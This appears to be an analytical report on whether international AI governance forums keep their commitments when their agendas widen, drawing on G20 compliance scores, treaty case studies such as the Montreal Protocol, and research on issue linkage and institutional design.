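# Mandate scope and follow-through in international AI governance forums

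## What mandate, scope and follow-through mean, and how follow-through is measured

International AI governance is the meetings, agreements and organisations through which governments try to coordinate how they handle artificial intelligence. Much of it runs through forums, which are recurring international meetings or bodies, some with a treaty and staff and some with neither. Governments make promises at these meetings, and many observers hold that a forum that takes on too many subjects stops carrying out its promises. Whether they are right matters if governments build a forum for frontier AI (the most capable AI systems at a given time), because they would have to decide whether it should cover only those systems or AI in general.

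A new forum would operate alongside large existing bodies. The G7 is an informal group of seven rich democracies, plus the European Union, whose leaders meet every year. The G20 adds big emerging economies such as China, India and Brazil, and more recently the African Union; its leaders have met since 2008. Both are summit-level bodies, meaning that heads of government, or ministers on their behalf, announce the group's decisions. The OECD is a Paris-based organisation of mostly wealthy countries, with permanent staff who gather data and draft standards. The United Nations has 193 member states, a founding treaty and a remit that covers almost every subject.

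### Scope, membership and powers

Governments have already faced the question of scope once, over the AI summits, a series of meetings that began at Bletchley Park in England in 2023. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025), which advises the planners of later summits, defines scope as the range of issues a forum addresses and the boundaries of its work. A mandate is the authority that members give the forum to deal with those issues and pursue particular goals. Members may write the mandate down or leave it implicit, so it may not match the forum's scope. For example, a host can put a subject on the agenda that the other members never agreed the forum should settle.

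Velasco and colleagues set out three possible scopes. The narrowest covers the safety of "advanced AI", their term for frontier AI. It would let members concentrate on serious risks, but would make them seem to care only about harm. The middle option covers the same systems but adds their benefits, such as faster scientific discovery and fair access for poorer countries. The widest includes subjects with no special link to frontier AI, such as misinformation in general or the future of work. It gives more countries a reason to attend, but makes it harder to decide who should take part and whether a subject needs coordination at that level. They recommend a core track on advanced AI and a second, more open track on AI in the public interest. They also argue that a clear scope helps a forum avoid duplicating others' work. Duplication is a risk wherever there is overlap, meaning that two or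 more organisations have authority over the same subject, often with many of the same members.

People often mix scope up with two other properties, the number of members and the strength of a forum's powers. All three vary separately, and real arrangements fill every combination:

| Scope | Members | Weak powers | Strong powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | Few | SALT I interim agreement (1972), a US–Soviet freeze on missile launchers | North Atlantic fishing accord (1995) between Canada, the European Community and the US, with stiff fines |
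| Narrow | Many | Limits on oil discharges from tankers, 1954–1978 | MARPOL, the ship-pollution convention, under which ports can detain a tanker |
| Broad | Few | G7 | European Union, whose court can enforce its law against members |
| Broad | Many | UN General Assembly | World Trade Organization, which can authorise retaliation |

(The European Union has "few" members only next to the UN, and the World Trade Organization is broad only in the sense that trade rules reach into farming, services, patents and much else.)

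The tanker cases come from *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996), a paper on why states keep their treaties. For more than twenty years, an international regime limited how much oil tankers could release at sea, but discharges ran at three to thirty times the legal limit or more. From 1978, the rules required tankers to carry separate ballast tanks. Ports could turn away or hold a ship without the right certificate, and a day's detention cost the operator about $20,000. Compliance became almost perfect. Both sets of rules covered oil from tankers, so scope cannot explain the change. Stronger powers probably explain a good deal of it, although a ballast tank is also much easier to inspect than a discharge in mid-ocean.

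Membership can also make follow-through harder to interpret. Downs and colleagues suggest that deeply cooperative arrangements may tend to be small because they leave out states that would often break the rules, but they say they do not know whether this trade-off between depth and size is real. A host who widens an AI summit's agenda usually invites more participants as well, so if the next summit delivers less, either change could be the cause.

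### From promise to result

A commitment is a government's or company's stated promise to do something, specific enough that someone can check whether it kept the promise. Follow-through means doing what was promised after the meeting. Researchers who score follow-through call it compliance.

The *Compliance Coding Manual for International Institutional Commitments* (2026), from the University of Toronto's Global Governance Program, probably has the most detailed rules for recognising a commitment. A sentence in a summit declaration qualifies if it is discrete, precise, politically binding and about the future, and if it binds the members themselves. Classification often depends on the verb. "We will" and "we pledge" count, while "we welcome" and "we look forward to" do not. "Developing countries should" does not count because it tells others what to do. "The OECD should" does count when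 the G7 writes it, because G7 members have enough influence in the OECD to make the action happen.

After a text is adopted, someone has to be responsible for carrying it out by a deadline, whether a ministry, a regulator or an international organisation. Someone also has to check that it is done. This can be a secretariat, whose permanent or semi-permanent staff keep records, prepare meetings and track commitments, or the members themselves through peer review, in which they assess one another's performance against an agreed standard. Falling short has to carry some consequence, even if only embarrassment.

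The tanker rules had most of this chain. The shipowner had to fit the tanks, the certificate showed whether he had done so, and a detained ship cost him money every day. By contrast, G20 leaders promised at New Delhi in 2023 to work together to "promote international cooperation and further discussions on international governance for AI". Raina and Batra (2024) later assessed this promise in *2023 G20 New Delhi Summit Final Compliance Report*. It passes the test for a commitment, but it has no named agency, date, check or penalty.

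The Toronto manual calls wording that supplies some of the missing links "compliance catalysts". It lists more than twenty, including a named agent, a timetable and a promise to review progress at the next summit. The list does not include penalties, which is unsurprising for bodies that the manual describes as informal and political, working through soft law.

### How the Toronto group scores compliance

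The G20 Research Group, a network of scholars and students based at the University of Toronto, has compliance data on G20 summits going back to 2008. A sister group has done the same work on the G7 since 1996, and the method is simple enough to do by hand.

The group first counts the commitments in the leaders' documents and picks a small number of "priority" ones. For each, an analyst writes guidelines on what counts as full or partial compliance. Others then search public sources, starting with government announcements, for what each member did between that summit and the next. A member gets +1 for full or nearly full compliance, 0 for partial compliance or work in progress, and −1 for doing nothing or next to nothing. The group averages the members' scores and converts the result to a percentage by adding 1, dividing by 2 and multiplying by 100.

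Take an invented promise by 20 governments. Twelve comply fully, five partly and three not at all. The scores add up to 12 + 0 − 3 = 9, and 9 divided by 20 is 0.45. The percentage is (0.45 + 1) ÷ 2 × 100, or 72.5%. Other patterns of behaviour can give the same figure:

| Full (+1) | Partial (0) | None (−1) | Average | Percentage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 5 | 3 | 0.45 | 72.5% |
| 9 | 11 | 0 | 0.45 | 72.5% |
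| 0 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 50% |

So 72.5% is neither the share of governments that kept the promise (60% in the first row and 45% in the second) nor the share of the promised work that got done. A score of 50% can mean that every member complied partly, or that half complied fully and the other half not at all. The percentage can also sound generous. The G20 Research Group's *2024 G20 Rio de Janeiro Summit Final Compliance Report* (2025) gives a score of 62% for a promise to support the African Union's economic integration, on which nine of 21 members complied fully, eight partly and four not at all.

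If analysts search everywhere and find no evidence that a member acted, the member gets −1, so a government that acts quietly can get the same score as one that did nothing. A government whose constitution prevents it from acting gets 0.

Measuring follow-through also requires choosing which commitments to score. Kirton and Warren (2024), in *The Rio Summit's Solid Decision-Making Performance*, count 174 commitments at Rio, of which the G20 Research Group assessed 13. Raina and Batra assessed nine for New Delhi, but sources disagree on the total there. Kirton and Warren put it at 242, while the G20 Research Group's *G20 2023 New Delhi Final Compliance Report* puts it at 290. These totals depend on coding decisions, such as whether an "and" splits one sentence into two commitments.

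Analysts choose promises first for their importance and to cover a spread of subjects, and the group does not claim that the sample is random. As secondary criteria, the Global Governance Program allows them to favour promises on which members can make measurable progress within a year and for which reliable information exists. These rules are sensible for a team with limited time, but they probably also tilt the sample towards promises that are easier to keep, or at least towards those where compliance is easier to see.

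### Shallow promises

A deeper problem is that governments choose what to promise. In the early 1990s, scholars including Abram Chayes, Antonia Chayes and Oran Young pointed out that states mostly keep their treaties even though breaking one rarely brings punishment. They concluded that enforcement matters little, and that failures come mainly from vague texts, lack of capacity or events outside a government's control. They therefore recommended better information, practical help and better ways of settling disputes.

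Downs and colleagues accepted the finding but rejected the conclusion. They imagine a school board member who wants to know whether cuts to music funding have done harm. She attends fifteen concerts in her own district, where rehearsals have fallen by 75%, and fifteen in a district that made no cuts. Orchestras in both districts make about equally few mistakes, so she decides that rehearsals are a waste of money. But the under-rehearsed orchestra may have switched to easier music. She can learn little from counting mistakes unless she also knows how hard the pieces were.

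The depth of a treaty commitment is how far it requires a state to do something it would not have done anyway. Shallow commitments get high compliance almost automatically. For example, the SALT I agreement froze land-based missile launchers at a level that both superpowers had more or less reached, and SALT II allowed the total number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70%.

The paper supports this with a simple model. Two states each charge a 100% tariff and consider cutting it by the same amount. Both gain if both cut, but each does better still by cheating while the other complies, and as the cut gets larger, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the deal. The only deterrent is that the victim goes back to high tariffs for a while. With the paper's numbers, two periods of retaliation are enough to protect a 5% cut, but even permanent retaliation cannot protect a cut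 of more than about 37%. Deeper deals need heavier punishment, so states that cannot or will not impose it end up signing shallow ones.

Downs and colleagues acknowledge that the arms treaties at the end of the Cold War are an awkward case for their argument, because they made large cuts without enforcement provisions. They reply that the Soviet Union was falling apart, so nobody can say what it would have done without the treaties. That may be right, but the same problem is the weak point of depth as a concept. Depth is measured against something that never happened, and the available stand-ins (the situation at signing, or the trend before it) are, by their own account, crude. Velasco and colleagues cite the Montreal Protocol of 1987 on ozone-depleting chemicals as a success that owed something to clear scope, while Downs and colleagues cite studies suggesting that it largely wrote down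 cuts which polluters were already willing to make.

All 20 G20 members received +1, or 100%, for the New Delhi promise on AI. Argentina's evidence included a seminar on web accessibility and AI, a regional conference, and a UN General Assembly resolution that every UN member had allowed to pass by consensus. Any G20 government could probably have met this standard.

The Toronto researchers know about this and have started to adjust for it. In a section added to the manual in March 2026, John Kirton, who directs the G20 Research Group, sorts G7 promises by their verbs. He counts "adopt" and "build" as high ambition and "reaffirm" and "continue" as low ambition. For the G7's 2025 summit at Kananaskis in Canada, he reports interim compliance of 78% with the ambitious promises and 35% with the unambitious ones, and calls the result perhaps paradoxical. Most of the gap arises because his method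 halves the scores of low-ambition promises before reporting them. Without the halving, compliance with those promises is about 70%, and the gap is about eight points.

Even a real gap would not refute Downs and colleagues, because a commitment with a strong verb can still lack depth. A government can promise to "adopt" a law that is already halfway through its parliament, and leaders may well save their strongest verbs for things they already expect to do.

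### Whether the summit caused the action

A government may fulfil even a deep promise for reasons unrelated to the summit. The Global Governance Program acknowledges this in its manual. It asks for conscious new effort after the summit but does not require proof of causation, and it accepts that a government which fulfils a promise by chance could count as compliant. A member that did everything before the summit, and does not undo it afterwards, can also get full marks. For example, if the promise is to ratify a treaty, a country that ratified years earlier scores +1 for staying in.

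Argentina's seminar, for example, took place ten days after the New Delhi summit ended and was the third in a series, so the leaders' declaration probably didn't prompt it. Argentina also got credit for joining a group of countries, launched at an OECD meeting, that supports a voluntary code of conduct for AI. This kind of double counting is especially likely in AI governance, because the same governments make similar promises in several forums, and one action can then count as evidence of success for each.

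To establish that a summit caused a country to act, researchers have to trace who decided what and when, look for officials citing the summit as their reason, and check whether similar countries that made no promise acted anyway. This is slower than scoring compliance, but compliance scores cannot replace it. That limits how well the scores can test whether scope affects follow-through. The G20 Research Group has begun to compare its scores with the number of subjects the G20 takes on. If the scores fell as the agenda grew, that would suggest that a wider scope weakens follow-through. But a forum could also raise its average score while widening its agenda, by making an easy promise about each new subject.

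## Why a broad agenda might weaken follow-through, and why it might help

A broad agenda might weaken follow-through because a forum's staff and its members' attention are limited. Each new subject brings more commitments, and because the host changes every year, the forum adds priorities faster than it drops old ones. Agreement across so many subjects also requires vaguer text. As a result, members may carry out a smaller share of what they promised. Each of these steps is plausible, but none is inevitable.

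### The argument against breadth, step by step

Limited attention is probably the most persuasive step in the argument that breadth weakens follow-through. Some forums have no secretariat, and the AI summits have relied heavily on each host's ability to organise a complex event quickly. An official who has to chase fifty promises has less time for each than one who has to chase five. But different officials can handle different subjects. If a finance forum adds health, health ministries do most of the new work, and finance officials are not much busier. Leaders still have only so much time, as do the few diplomats who cover every meeting for small countries. Breadth therefore does most harm where the same people handle everything. That could well be the case for AI, since a government may have only one small team that understands frontier systems.

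New subjects tend to bring commitments because ministers want something to show for a meeting. A subject on the agenda usually gets a paragraph in the declaration, and that paragraph usually includes a commitment. But members can discuss a subject without promising anything. Velasco and colleagues recommend something close to this for the AI summits. Governments would concentrate their political declarations on the core track on advanced AI, while the more open track could produce other kinds of results.

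Rotating hosts make it harder to keep an agenda narrow. A host has about a year to leave a mark, and adding a subject pleases somebody, while dropping one annoys the country or ministry that cares about it. Still, agendas can shrink. By every available count, G20 leaders made fewer commitments at Rio in 2024 than at New Delhi in 2023. Members can also limit the host's control over the agenda. Velasco and colleagues propose a "troika", in which the previous, current and next hosts work together, and a multi-year roadmap that a committee of the core members keeps up to date. They also see a drawback in limiting hosts too much, because hosts who can shape a summit to suit themselves put their leaders' prestige behind it, and negotiators use that prestige to get commitments from other governments.

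How vague a forum's texts are probably depends more on who its members are than on how many subjects they discuss. More subjects do give each member more chances to block a deal until it gets something extra, and drafters may blur a sentence to get past the objection. But twenty governments that disagree about AI will write a vague sentence about it even if nothing else is on the agenda. It is also unclear whether vagueness raises or lowers compliance scores. A vague promise gives officials no definite task, which should reduce follow-through, but almost any action satisfies it, as with the G20's New Delhi promise about AI, which received a perfect score. A broad forum with vague texts could therefore score higher than a narrow forum with precise ones.

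### An invented example

Suppose that all the steps hold, that a forum has enough staff to monitor 20 commitments, and that governments keep 80% of monitored commitments and 40% of the rest. The table shows the results as the agenda grows.

| Commitments made | Monitored and kept | Unmonitored and kept | Total kept | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 16 | 0 | 16 | 80% |
| 50 | 16 | 12 | 28 | 56% |
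| 100 | 16 | 32 | 48 | 48% |
| 200 | 16 | 72 | 88 | 44% |

Critics of broad agendas can point out that the share of promises that governments keep has fallen from 80% to 44%, while defenders can reply that the number kept has risen from 16 to 88. Both are correct, so settling the dispute requires some view of which promises are worth keeping.

Suppose ten of the promises matter far more than the others. The narrow forum monitors all ten, and governments keep eight. The broad forum can do equally well if it puts all ten on its list of 20. If it picks the list at random, an average of only one of the ten will be on it, and governments will keep an average of 4.4 of the ten. If it leaves out all ten, governments will keep four. A broad agenda therefore need not reduce follow-through on the important promises, provided that somebody is willing to say which ones they are, which is awkward in a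 forum where every member wants its own subject on the list.

The example also assumes that the forum deserves credit for the 40%. Governments might have done all those things anyway. In that case the forum contributes only what monitoring adds, which is 40 percentage points on 20 promises, or eight promises. That figure is the same whether the forum makes 20 commitments or 200. Breadth then neither helps nor harms follow-through, though the work of negotiating the other 180 commitments is wasted. Breadth does help if unmonitored promises sometimes change behaviour, perhaps by giving a ministry an argument in a budget dispute.

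The outcome depends heavily on whether the forum's monitoring capacity stays at 20 commitments. If new subjects bring enough money and staff to monitor all 200, governments keep 160. If the extra negotiations take so much staff time that the forum can monitor only five, governments still keep 82. That is only slightly below 88, but the number kept because of the forum has fallen from eight to two, and neither the rate nor the total would show this loss. This version of the argument against a broad agenda is the hardest to answer.

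### Trading one subject for another

The main theoretical case for breadth is issue linkage, which means trading a concession on one subject for a gain on another. For example, suppose country A wants country B to open its market to A's farm goods, and A would gain 5 from this while B would lose 2. B wants access to A's fishing waters, from which B would gain 4 and A would lose 3. Neither country will make its concession for nothing, so separate forums on farming and fishing would both fail. A forum that covers both subjects can arrange a swap that leaves each country better off by 2.

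Governments do make such trades. Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal (2001), in *The Rational Design of International Institutions*, give the example of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which offered peaceful nuclear technology to states that agreed to forgo nuclear weapons. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024), a set of case studies, describes similar inducements. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear facilities but also supports civilian nuclear power, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons polices the ban on those weapons but also helps its members with peaceful chemistry. Each organisation has a second subject that gives countries a reason to join, although people tend to think of both as narrow security bodies.

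Koremenos and her co-authors assume that governments design institutions deliberately, to serve their own goals. From this they develop conjectures about which designs governments will choose, three of which concern scope:

- Scope increases "with greater heterogeneity among larger numbers of actors". Similar countries can often settle on a common policy without a trade. Countries that differ will value subjects differently, so they have something to swap. For example, rich countries that want environmental rules have often had to link them to development and technology, because they need poorer countries to take part.
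- Scope increases with the severity of the distribution problem, meaning how strongly members prefer different versions of a deal. If a rule benefits a few countries and others bear the costs, a deal on another subject can compensate the losers.
- Scope increases with the severity of the enforcement problem, meaning how tempting it is to cheat. An American government under domestic pressure to put tariffs on European wine may hold back because Europe could retaliate against American beef.

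A dispute over where to regulate intellectual property runs counter to the argument that a broad agenda weakens follow-through. The obvious place was the World Intellectual Property Organization, a specialised UN agency. The countries that produce most patents moved the subject to the World Trade Organization, a broader body, because they wanted countries to follow the rules and it had better means of enforcement.

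Koremenos and colleagues also argue that governments don't link every subject to every other because each new one requires more bargaining, gives members another opportunity to hold up the deal, and increases the risk that failure on one subject will cause failure on the others. They expect governments to widen the scope until the drawbacks of adding one more subject roughly equal the benefits.

A narrow treaty does not stop governments from linking it to disputes over other subjects. New START has a narrow subject, limits on American and Russian nuclear weapons. Russia still suspended its participation in 2023, and President Putin gave Western support for Ukraine as the main reason.

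These conjectures are about what governments will choose, not whether broad forums keep their promises. But they suggest a problem with comparing the records of broad and narrow forums. If governments widen a forum's scope when members disagree or are tempted to cheat, broad forums will get the harder problems. They could then have worse records than narrow forums even if breadth was helping them.

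Linkage also requires that governments have something to trade. European retaliation is a credible threat because American farmers want to sell beef in Europe. The French hosts of the 2025 AI summit added tracks on the future of work and on innovation and culture, but it is hard to see what any government could have withheld on those subjects to make another keep a promise about frontier AI. Unless members have made one promise conditional on another, a declaration that lists many subjects has the drawbacks of breadth and few of the benefits. Koremenos and her co-authors expect severe enforcement problems to produce restricted membership as well as wider scope. If cheating is the main worry about frontier AI, their theory suggests a small group that links several subjects, rather than a safety-only club or a summit open to everyone.

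### Studies of many organisations

The best-known statistical studies of how international organisations perform were designed to test explanations other than agenda breadth, so they don't settle whether a broad agenda weakens or helps follow-through.

Lall (2017), in *Beyond Institutional Design*, studied 53 organisations, most of them in fields such as development, health, education, the environment and humanitarian aid. He measured performance with ratings by five donor governments (Australia, Britain, Denmark, the Netherlands and Sweden), which between them covered whether an organisation met its objectives, used money well and responded to the people it dealt with. He measured each organisation's autonomy from its member states with two indices. One, based on a survey of officials and on financial accounts, covered autonomy in practice: whether staff propose policies, draft the budget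 and prepare the agenda, whether members decide by majority vote, and how much money comes from sources other than governments. The other covered the organisation's formal rules on the same points.

The two indexes were only loosely related, with a correlation of 0.35. Autonomy in practice was associated with better performance in all six of Lall's main regressions, significantly so at the 1% level in five of them. The exception used Denmark's ratings, which covered only 17 organisations. An extra point on the practical index was associated with a rise of about 0.11 in an organisation's average rating, on a scale from 0 to 1. Autonomy on paper had no significant relationship with performance in any of the six regressions.

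Lall argues that governments set up an organisation to pursue a common interest and later interfere with it to pursue their own. He illustrates this with two food agencies in Rome, the Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) and the World Food Programme. Both have near-universal membership and about 4,000 staff, but the World Food Programme had the eighth-highest average rating among the 50 organisations he plots and the FAO the fifth-lowest. The FAO's constitution provides for majority votes, yet its members almost always decide by consensus. In its early years, the big food exporters blocked plans for a global food reserve because they feared it would lower prices. World Food Programme staff, by contrast, pushed through projects in Cuba and Vietnam during the Cold War despite informal American opposition.

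Lall's account of the FAO suggests that failure may narrow an organisation's work. This makes it harder to use the contrast between the FAO and the World Food Programme as evidence for narrow mandates. The FAO's founders wanted it to end hunger, improve nutrition and raise rural living standards, while the World Food Programme had the more definite job of using food aid for development and emergencies. But interference by member states reduced the FAO to a narrow range of tasks that threatened nobody, such as compiling statistics and drafting voluntary codes.

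Lall's variables do not include the breadth of an organisation's mandate. In one check, his results held after he controlled for the five most common fields of work, but this adjusts for which subjects an organisation deals with, not how many. His data also cover only one point in time, so some organisations may have gained their freedom because they were successful. He tried to rule this out with a further statistical test, but advises caution about the result. His later book, *Making International Institutions Work* (2023), extends the research to 54 institutions and again blames interference by states more than bureaucrats escaping their control. Most summit-level forums have few staff or none, so they are hard to place on his scale. His findings apply more directly to organisations such as the OECD, to which summits often assign follow-up on their promises.

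*Decision-making in international organizations* (Sommerer, Squatrito and colleagues, 2021) measures how fast the output of decisions grew in each of 30 organisations between 1980 and 2011. Organisations that moved from unanimity towards majority voting produced more decisions in the long run. Neither giving powers to independent officials nor giving access to outsiders such as charities and businesses had a similar effect on its own. Access helped where majority voting was more common, and the effect of giving officials powers depended on how much access outsiders had.

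Sommerer and colleagues test three design features, but scope is not one of them, and they count decisions adopted, which may or may not lead to action. They also contrast the European Union, which produces hundreds of decisions a year, with the UN's main bodies, which are prone to deadlock. Both organizations have very broad mandates, so breadth alone cannot explain the deadlock. The UN also has about seven times as many members, some of which hold vetoes in the Security Council.

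### Narrow agreements and the Montreal Protocol

Some narrow agreements have failed badly. The Biological Weapons Convention covers a single class of weapon but has no formal inspection system. The Soviet Union secretly developed biological weapons while it was a member, and the outside world found out from defectors. The Chemical Weapons Convention is about as narrow, but its inspectors can visit any member state and oversee the destruction of stockpiles. That treaty has had failures too, notably in Syria. Even so, Wasil and colleagues conclude that the lack of verification undermined the biological treaty, and its scope can hardly be to blame.

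Advocates of narrow scope, such as Velasco and colleagues, often cite the 1987 Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals as a success. The original text named eight substances, five chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and three halons, and set limits on each. Governments had to meet those limits to comply, and officials could check by comparing the tonnes produced, imported and exported with the limit for that year.

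The protocol had other advantages, however. A few chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, so governments could achieve a great deal by regulating them. These companies were already developing CFC substitutes for use in refrigerators and air conditioners, and expected to sell them. Treaties on greenhouse gases also have a well-defined subject, but almost everyone burns fossil fuels, replacing them costs far more, and global emissions have kept rising. A narrow scope lets negotiators choose a problem with few producers and a cheap solution, but it does not make a hard problem easy.

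The protocol's members also agreed to stop trading the controlled chemicals with countries that stayed outside, so a country that refused to join risked losing suppliers and customers. The ozone layer protects everyone, including countries that do nothing to preserve it. Koremenos and colleagues use CFCs as an example of a problem where it is virtually impossible to stop free riding, which means enjoying a benefit without contributing to it. The trade restriction gave members a benefit they could withhold from free riders.

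In 1990, members agreed that richer countries would pay into a fund to help poorer ones cover the cost of switching. China and India, where many people were about to buy their first refrigerators, joined the protocol only after that agreement.

Both measures look a lot like issue linkage. The trade restrictions dealt with an enforcement problem, and the fund compensated countries that would have lost out. So the standard example of a narrow agreement had a narrow goal but used trade and development finance to reach it. These advantages all arrived within a few years of one another, and some of the cuts might have happened without a treaty, so nobody can say how much of the result came from clear scope. Clear scope probably helped most by making promises precise enough to check. A few companies make the most capable AI systems, just as a few made CFCs, but the AI companies have no safer substitute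 ready to sell.

The Montreal Protocol's scope has grown. Members added further ozone-depleting chemicals in the 1990s. In 2016 they added hydrofluorocarbons, which barely harm the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases. Industry had adopted them largely because the protocol was phasing out CFCs.

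## The G20: from financial crisis to twenty-two working groups and back

The G20's agenda has widened much further than the Montreal Protocol's. In 2008 its leaders met to deal with a banking crisis. By 2025 their officials were also discussing tourism, culture and disaster risk, and in 2026 the United States, as host, cut most of the added topics. The G20 Research Group's scores for the summits of 2008 to 2024 do not show that follow-through got worse as the agenda widened, although the scores could miss a good deal.

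### The crisis summits of 2008 and 2009

The G20 began in 1999 as a meeting of finance ministers and central bank governors. Its leaders first met in Washington in November 2008, when many of the world's banks were close to collapse, and met again in London and Pittsburgh in 2009. Their agenda was narrow, but they made many commitments. Kirton (2026), in *G20@20 Review's Recommendations and G20 Compliance*, counts 95 at Washington, including 57 about financial regulation and 14 about reforming bodies such as the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank.

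Governments carried out many of the promises they made at the three summits. The South African G20 Presidency's *G20@20 Review Final Report* (2025), which draws on a survey of members, describes the main results. Members gave the IMF and the World Bank more money and set up the Financial Stability Board to coordinate financial regulation. They also promised to act against tax havens and end bank secrecy. An OECD-based forum then began peer reviews of national tax laws, and in 2014 G20 leaders endorsed a common standard for tax authorities to exchange information automatically.

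Other promises are harder to judge. The London summit is famous for a $5 trillion stimulus. Governments did spend heavily, but China had announced its package days before the Washington summit, and the American one became law six weeks before London. Leaders also promised not to raise new trade barriers. About half the members in the survey rated this "standstill" among the G20's most effective outcomes. Yet members also listed it among the commitments that would have the biggest impact if fully carried out, which suggests that governments have not fully kept it.

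The narrow agenda may have helped, but fear probably helped more. Every government wanted to stop the same collapse, and one member said in the survey that the incentive to coordinate shrank once the world economy improved.

The G20's agenda was already broad when the COVID-19 pandemic began, but the group could still act in an emergency. In 2020 its governments agreed to suspend debt payments by the poorest countries, which deferred more than $5 billion, and in 2022 they launched a Pandemic Fund with initial pledges of $1.4 billion. Members rated the G20's response to the pandemic below its response to the financial crisis on almost every measure, but relations between several of them had also worsened by 2020.

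### How the agenda grew

The G20 has no charter or permanent staff, so each host is largely free to add subjects. Members created a task force on the digital economy in 2016, followed by working groups on health (2017), education (2018), tourism (2020), culture (2021) and research and innovation (2024).

Xolisa Mabhongo was South Africa's sherpa, the official who negotiates on a leader's behalf. He recalled in Channel Africa's *G20 leaders receive report on forum’s achievements, future focus* that the sherpas oversaw only about six working groups when Mexico hosted in 2012. By South Africa's presidency in 2025, the G20 had 22 working groups, three task forces and 13 engagement groups, according to Romero and Patrick (2025), in *The G20 Agenda Is Shifting from the Global South to America First*. (Engagement groups are the channels through which businesses, trade unions, scientists and others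 advise governments. The 22 probably include groups run by finance ministries, which Mabhongo's six do not.)

The table below shows how many commitments leaders made at each summit and how many the Toronto researchers scored. The figures come from Kirton's *The Substantial Performance of the G20’s 2025 Johannesburg Summit* (2025), except the compliance figure for Rio, which is the G20 Research Group's final one. The "subjects" column gives the number of categories in Kirton's 2026 breakdown that contain at least one commitment.

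| Summit | Commitments | Subjects | Scored | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington 2008 | 95 | 8 | 10 | 77% |
| London 2009 | 129 | 10 | 10 | 60% |
| Pittsburgh 2009 | 128 | 15 | 17 | 69% |
| Toronto 2010 | 61 | 11 | 16 | 70% |
| Seoul 2010 | 153 | 15 | 42 | 67% |
| Cannes 2011 | 282 | 16 | 26 | 71% |
| Los Cabos 2012 | 180 | 15 | 21 | 77% |
| St Petersburg 2013 | 281 | 16 | 27 | 67% |
| Brisbane 2014 | 205 | 15 | 29 | 71% |
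| Antalya 2015 | 198 | 17 | 24 | 71% |
| Hangzhou 2016 | 213 | 20 | 34 | 70% |
| Hamburg 2017 | 529 | 21 | 43 | 65% |
| Buenos Aires 2018 | 128 | 18 | 25 | 78% |
| Osaka 2019 | 143 | 18 | 25 | 74% |
| Riyadh 2020 | 107 | 19 | 27 | 78% |
| Rome 2021 | 225 | 19 | 25 | 71% |
| Bali 2022 | 223 | 22 | 15 | 79% |
| New Delhi 2023 | 242 | 20 | 9 | 85% |
| Rio de Janeiro 2024 | 174 | 22 | 13 | 70% |

The number of commitments fluctuated, and it depends partly on how much leaders publish. They issued ten documents with almost 35,000 words at Hamburg, but only one document at each summit since 2020. The number of subjects is a better measure of scope, and it nearly tripled.

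The mix of subjects changed even more. Macroeconomic policy and financial regulation accounted for 63 of the 95 commitments at Washington but only 11 of the 174 at Rio. Leaders made 195 commitments at Johannesburg in 2025, including 13 on culture and tourism, eight on macroeconomic policy and eight on financial regulation.

Many members think the G20 has taken on too much. In mid-2025, 20 of the 21 members answered a survey by the South African G20 Presidency, and three quarters of them said the G20 had become less effective. They blamed geopolitical tension, an overly broad agenda and too little continuity from year to year. About 40% rated its work on culture and tourism as ineffective. Only one in five rated the G20 as effective at carrying out and monitoring its commitments.

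### Whether compliance fell as commitments multiplied

Across the 19 summits, there is a weak negative correlation, about −0.2, between the number of commitments and compliance. Without the Hamburg summit, the correlation is about zero.

The correlation between the number of subjects and compliance is about +0.3, so broader summits scored slightly better. With only 19 summits, chance could easily produce correlations of this size. Average compliance also rose, from 70% for the summits of 2008 to 2016 to 75% for those of 2017 to 2024. (Two of the scores are doubtful. Kirton's raw averages for Osaka and New Delhi convert to 78% and 95%, not the 74% and 85% he prints. Using the higher figures makes little difference to the correlation with the number of commitments.)

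The scores therefore do not show the decline that critics of the broad agenda assert. Nor do they show that members neglect the newer subjects:

| Subject | Commitments, 2008–2024 | Compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Macroeconomic policy | 530 | 81% |
| Terrorism | 49 | 77% |
| Financial regulation | 325 | 76% |
| Labour and employment | 193 | 76% |
| Taxation | 116 | 75% |
| Digital economy | 150 | 75% |
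| Migration and refugees | 35 | 74% |
| Energy | 200 | 71% |
| Health | 177 | 70% |
| Climate change | 180 | 70% |
| Food and agriculture | 192 | 70% |
| Infrastructure | 56 | 70% |
| Reform of financial institutions | 176 | 69% |
| Environment | 156 | 69% |
| Development | 415 | 68% |
| Trade | 213 | 67% |
| Gender equality | 124 | 65% |
| Crime and corruption | 148 | 60% |
| Regional security | 5 | 48% |

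Macroeconomic policy, the G20's original core, ranks first. But trade, on the agenda since 2008, ranks near the bottom, while the digital economy, added in 2015, ranks well. The figure for regional security comes from a single assessment.

### What predicts compliance

Kirton uses the same data to ask whether "the more the merrier" or "fewer for focus" is better advice for G20 leaders. He compares the number of commitments on each subject with compliance and finds that the evidence on balance favours making more commitments. However, the relationship is loose, with a correlation across subjects of only about 0.25 if regional security is left out. Governments also probably make the most commitments on subjects they already care about, and would keep more of those commitments anyway.

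Kirton's finding, if correct, suggests that members follow through better on subjects that leaders give a lot of attention. This is close to what critics of broad agendas argue, and it does not support having a broad agenda.

Kirton also summarises studies by a dozen analysts, most of whom took one subject each and looked for features of summits and commitments that were associated with higher compliance. Compliance was higher on climate, the environment, labour and infrastructure when the relevant ministers met, and on macroeconomic policy, energy and gender equality when commitments were strongly worded. Compliance on climate was also higher when commitments had short deadlines or referred to the UN's climate body. Development was the only subject on which compliance was higher when there were fewer commitments.

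These results are suggestive at best. The number of scored promises ranges from nine on infrastructure to 61 on development, and an analyst who tests many features on so few cases will find some matches by luck. Governments may also set deadlines for promises they already know they can keep. The Toronto group also offers a simulator, developed by Jessica Rapson and listed in the G20 Research Group's *G20 Analysis*, that estimates how likely each member is to keep a given promise.

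### What the scores would miss

Compliance scores based on nine or ten promises can easily leave out what mattered most at a summit. London in 2009 has the lowest score of any G20 summit and New Delhi in 2023 the highest, but hardly anyone who follows the G20 would call them the worst and the best. Kirton himself gives London an A and New Delhi a B+ when he grades summits on a wider set of measures.

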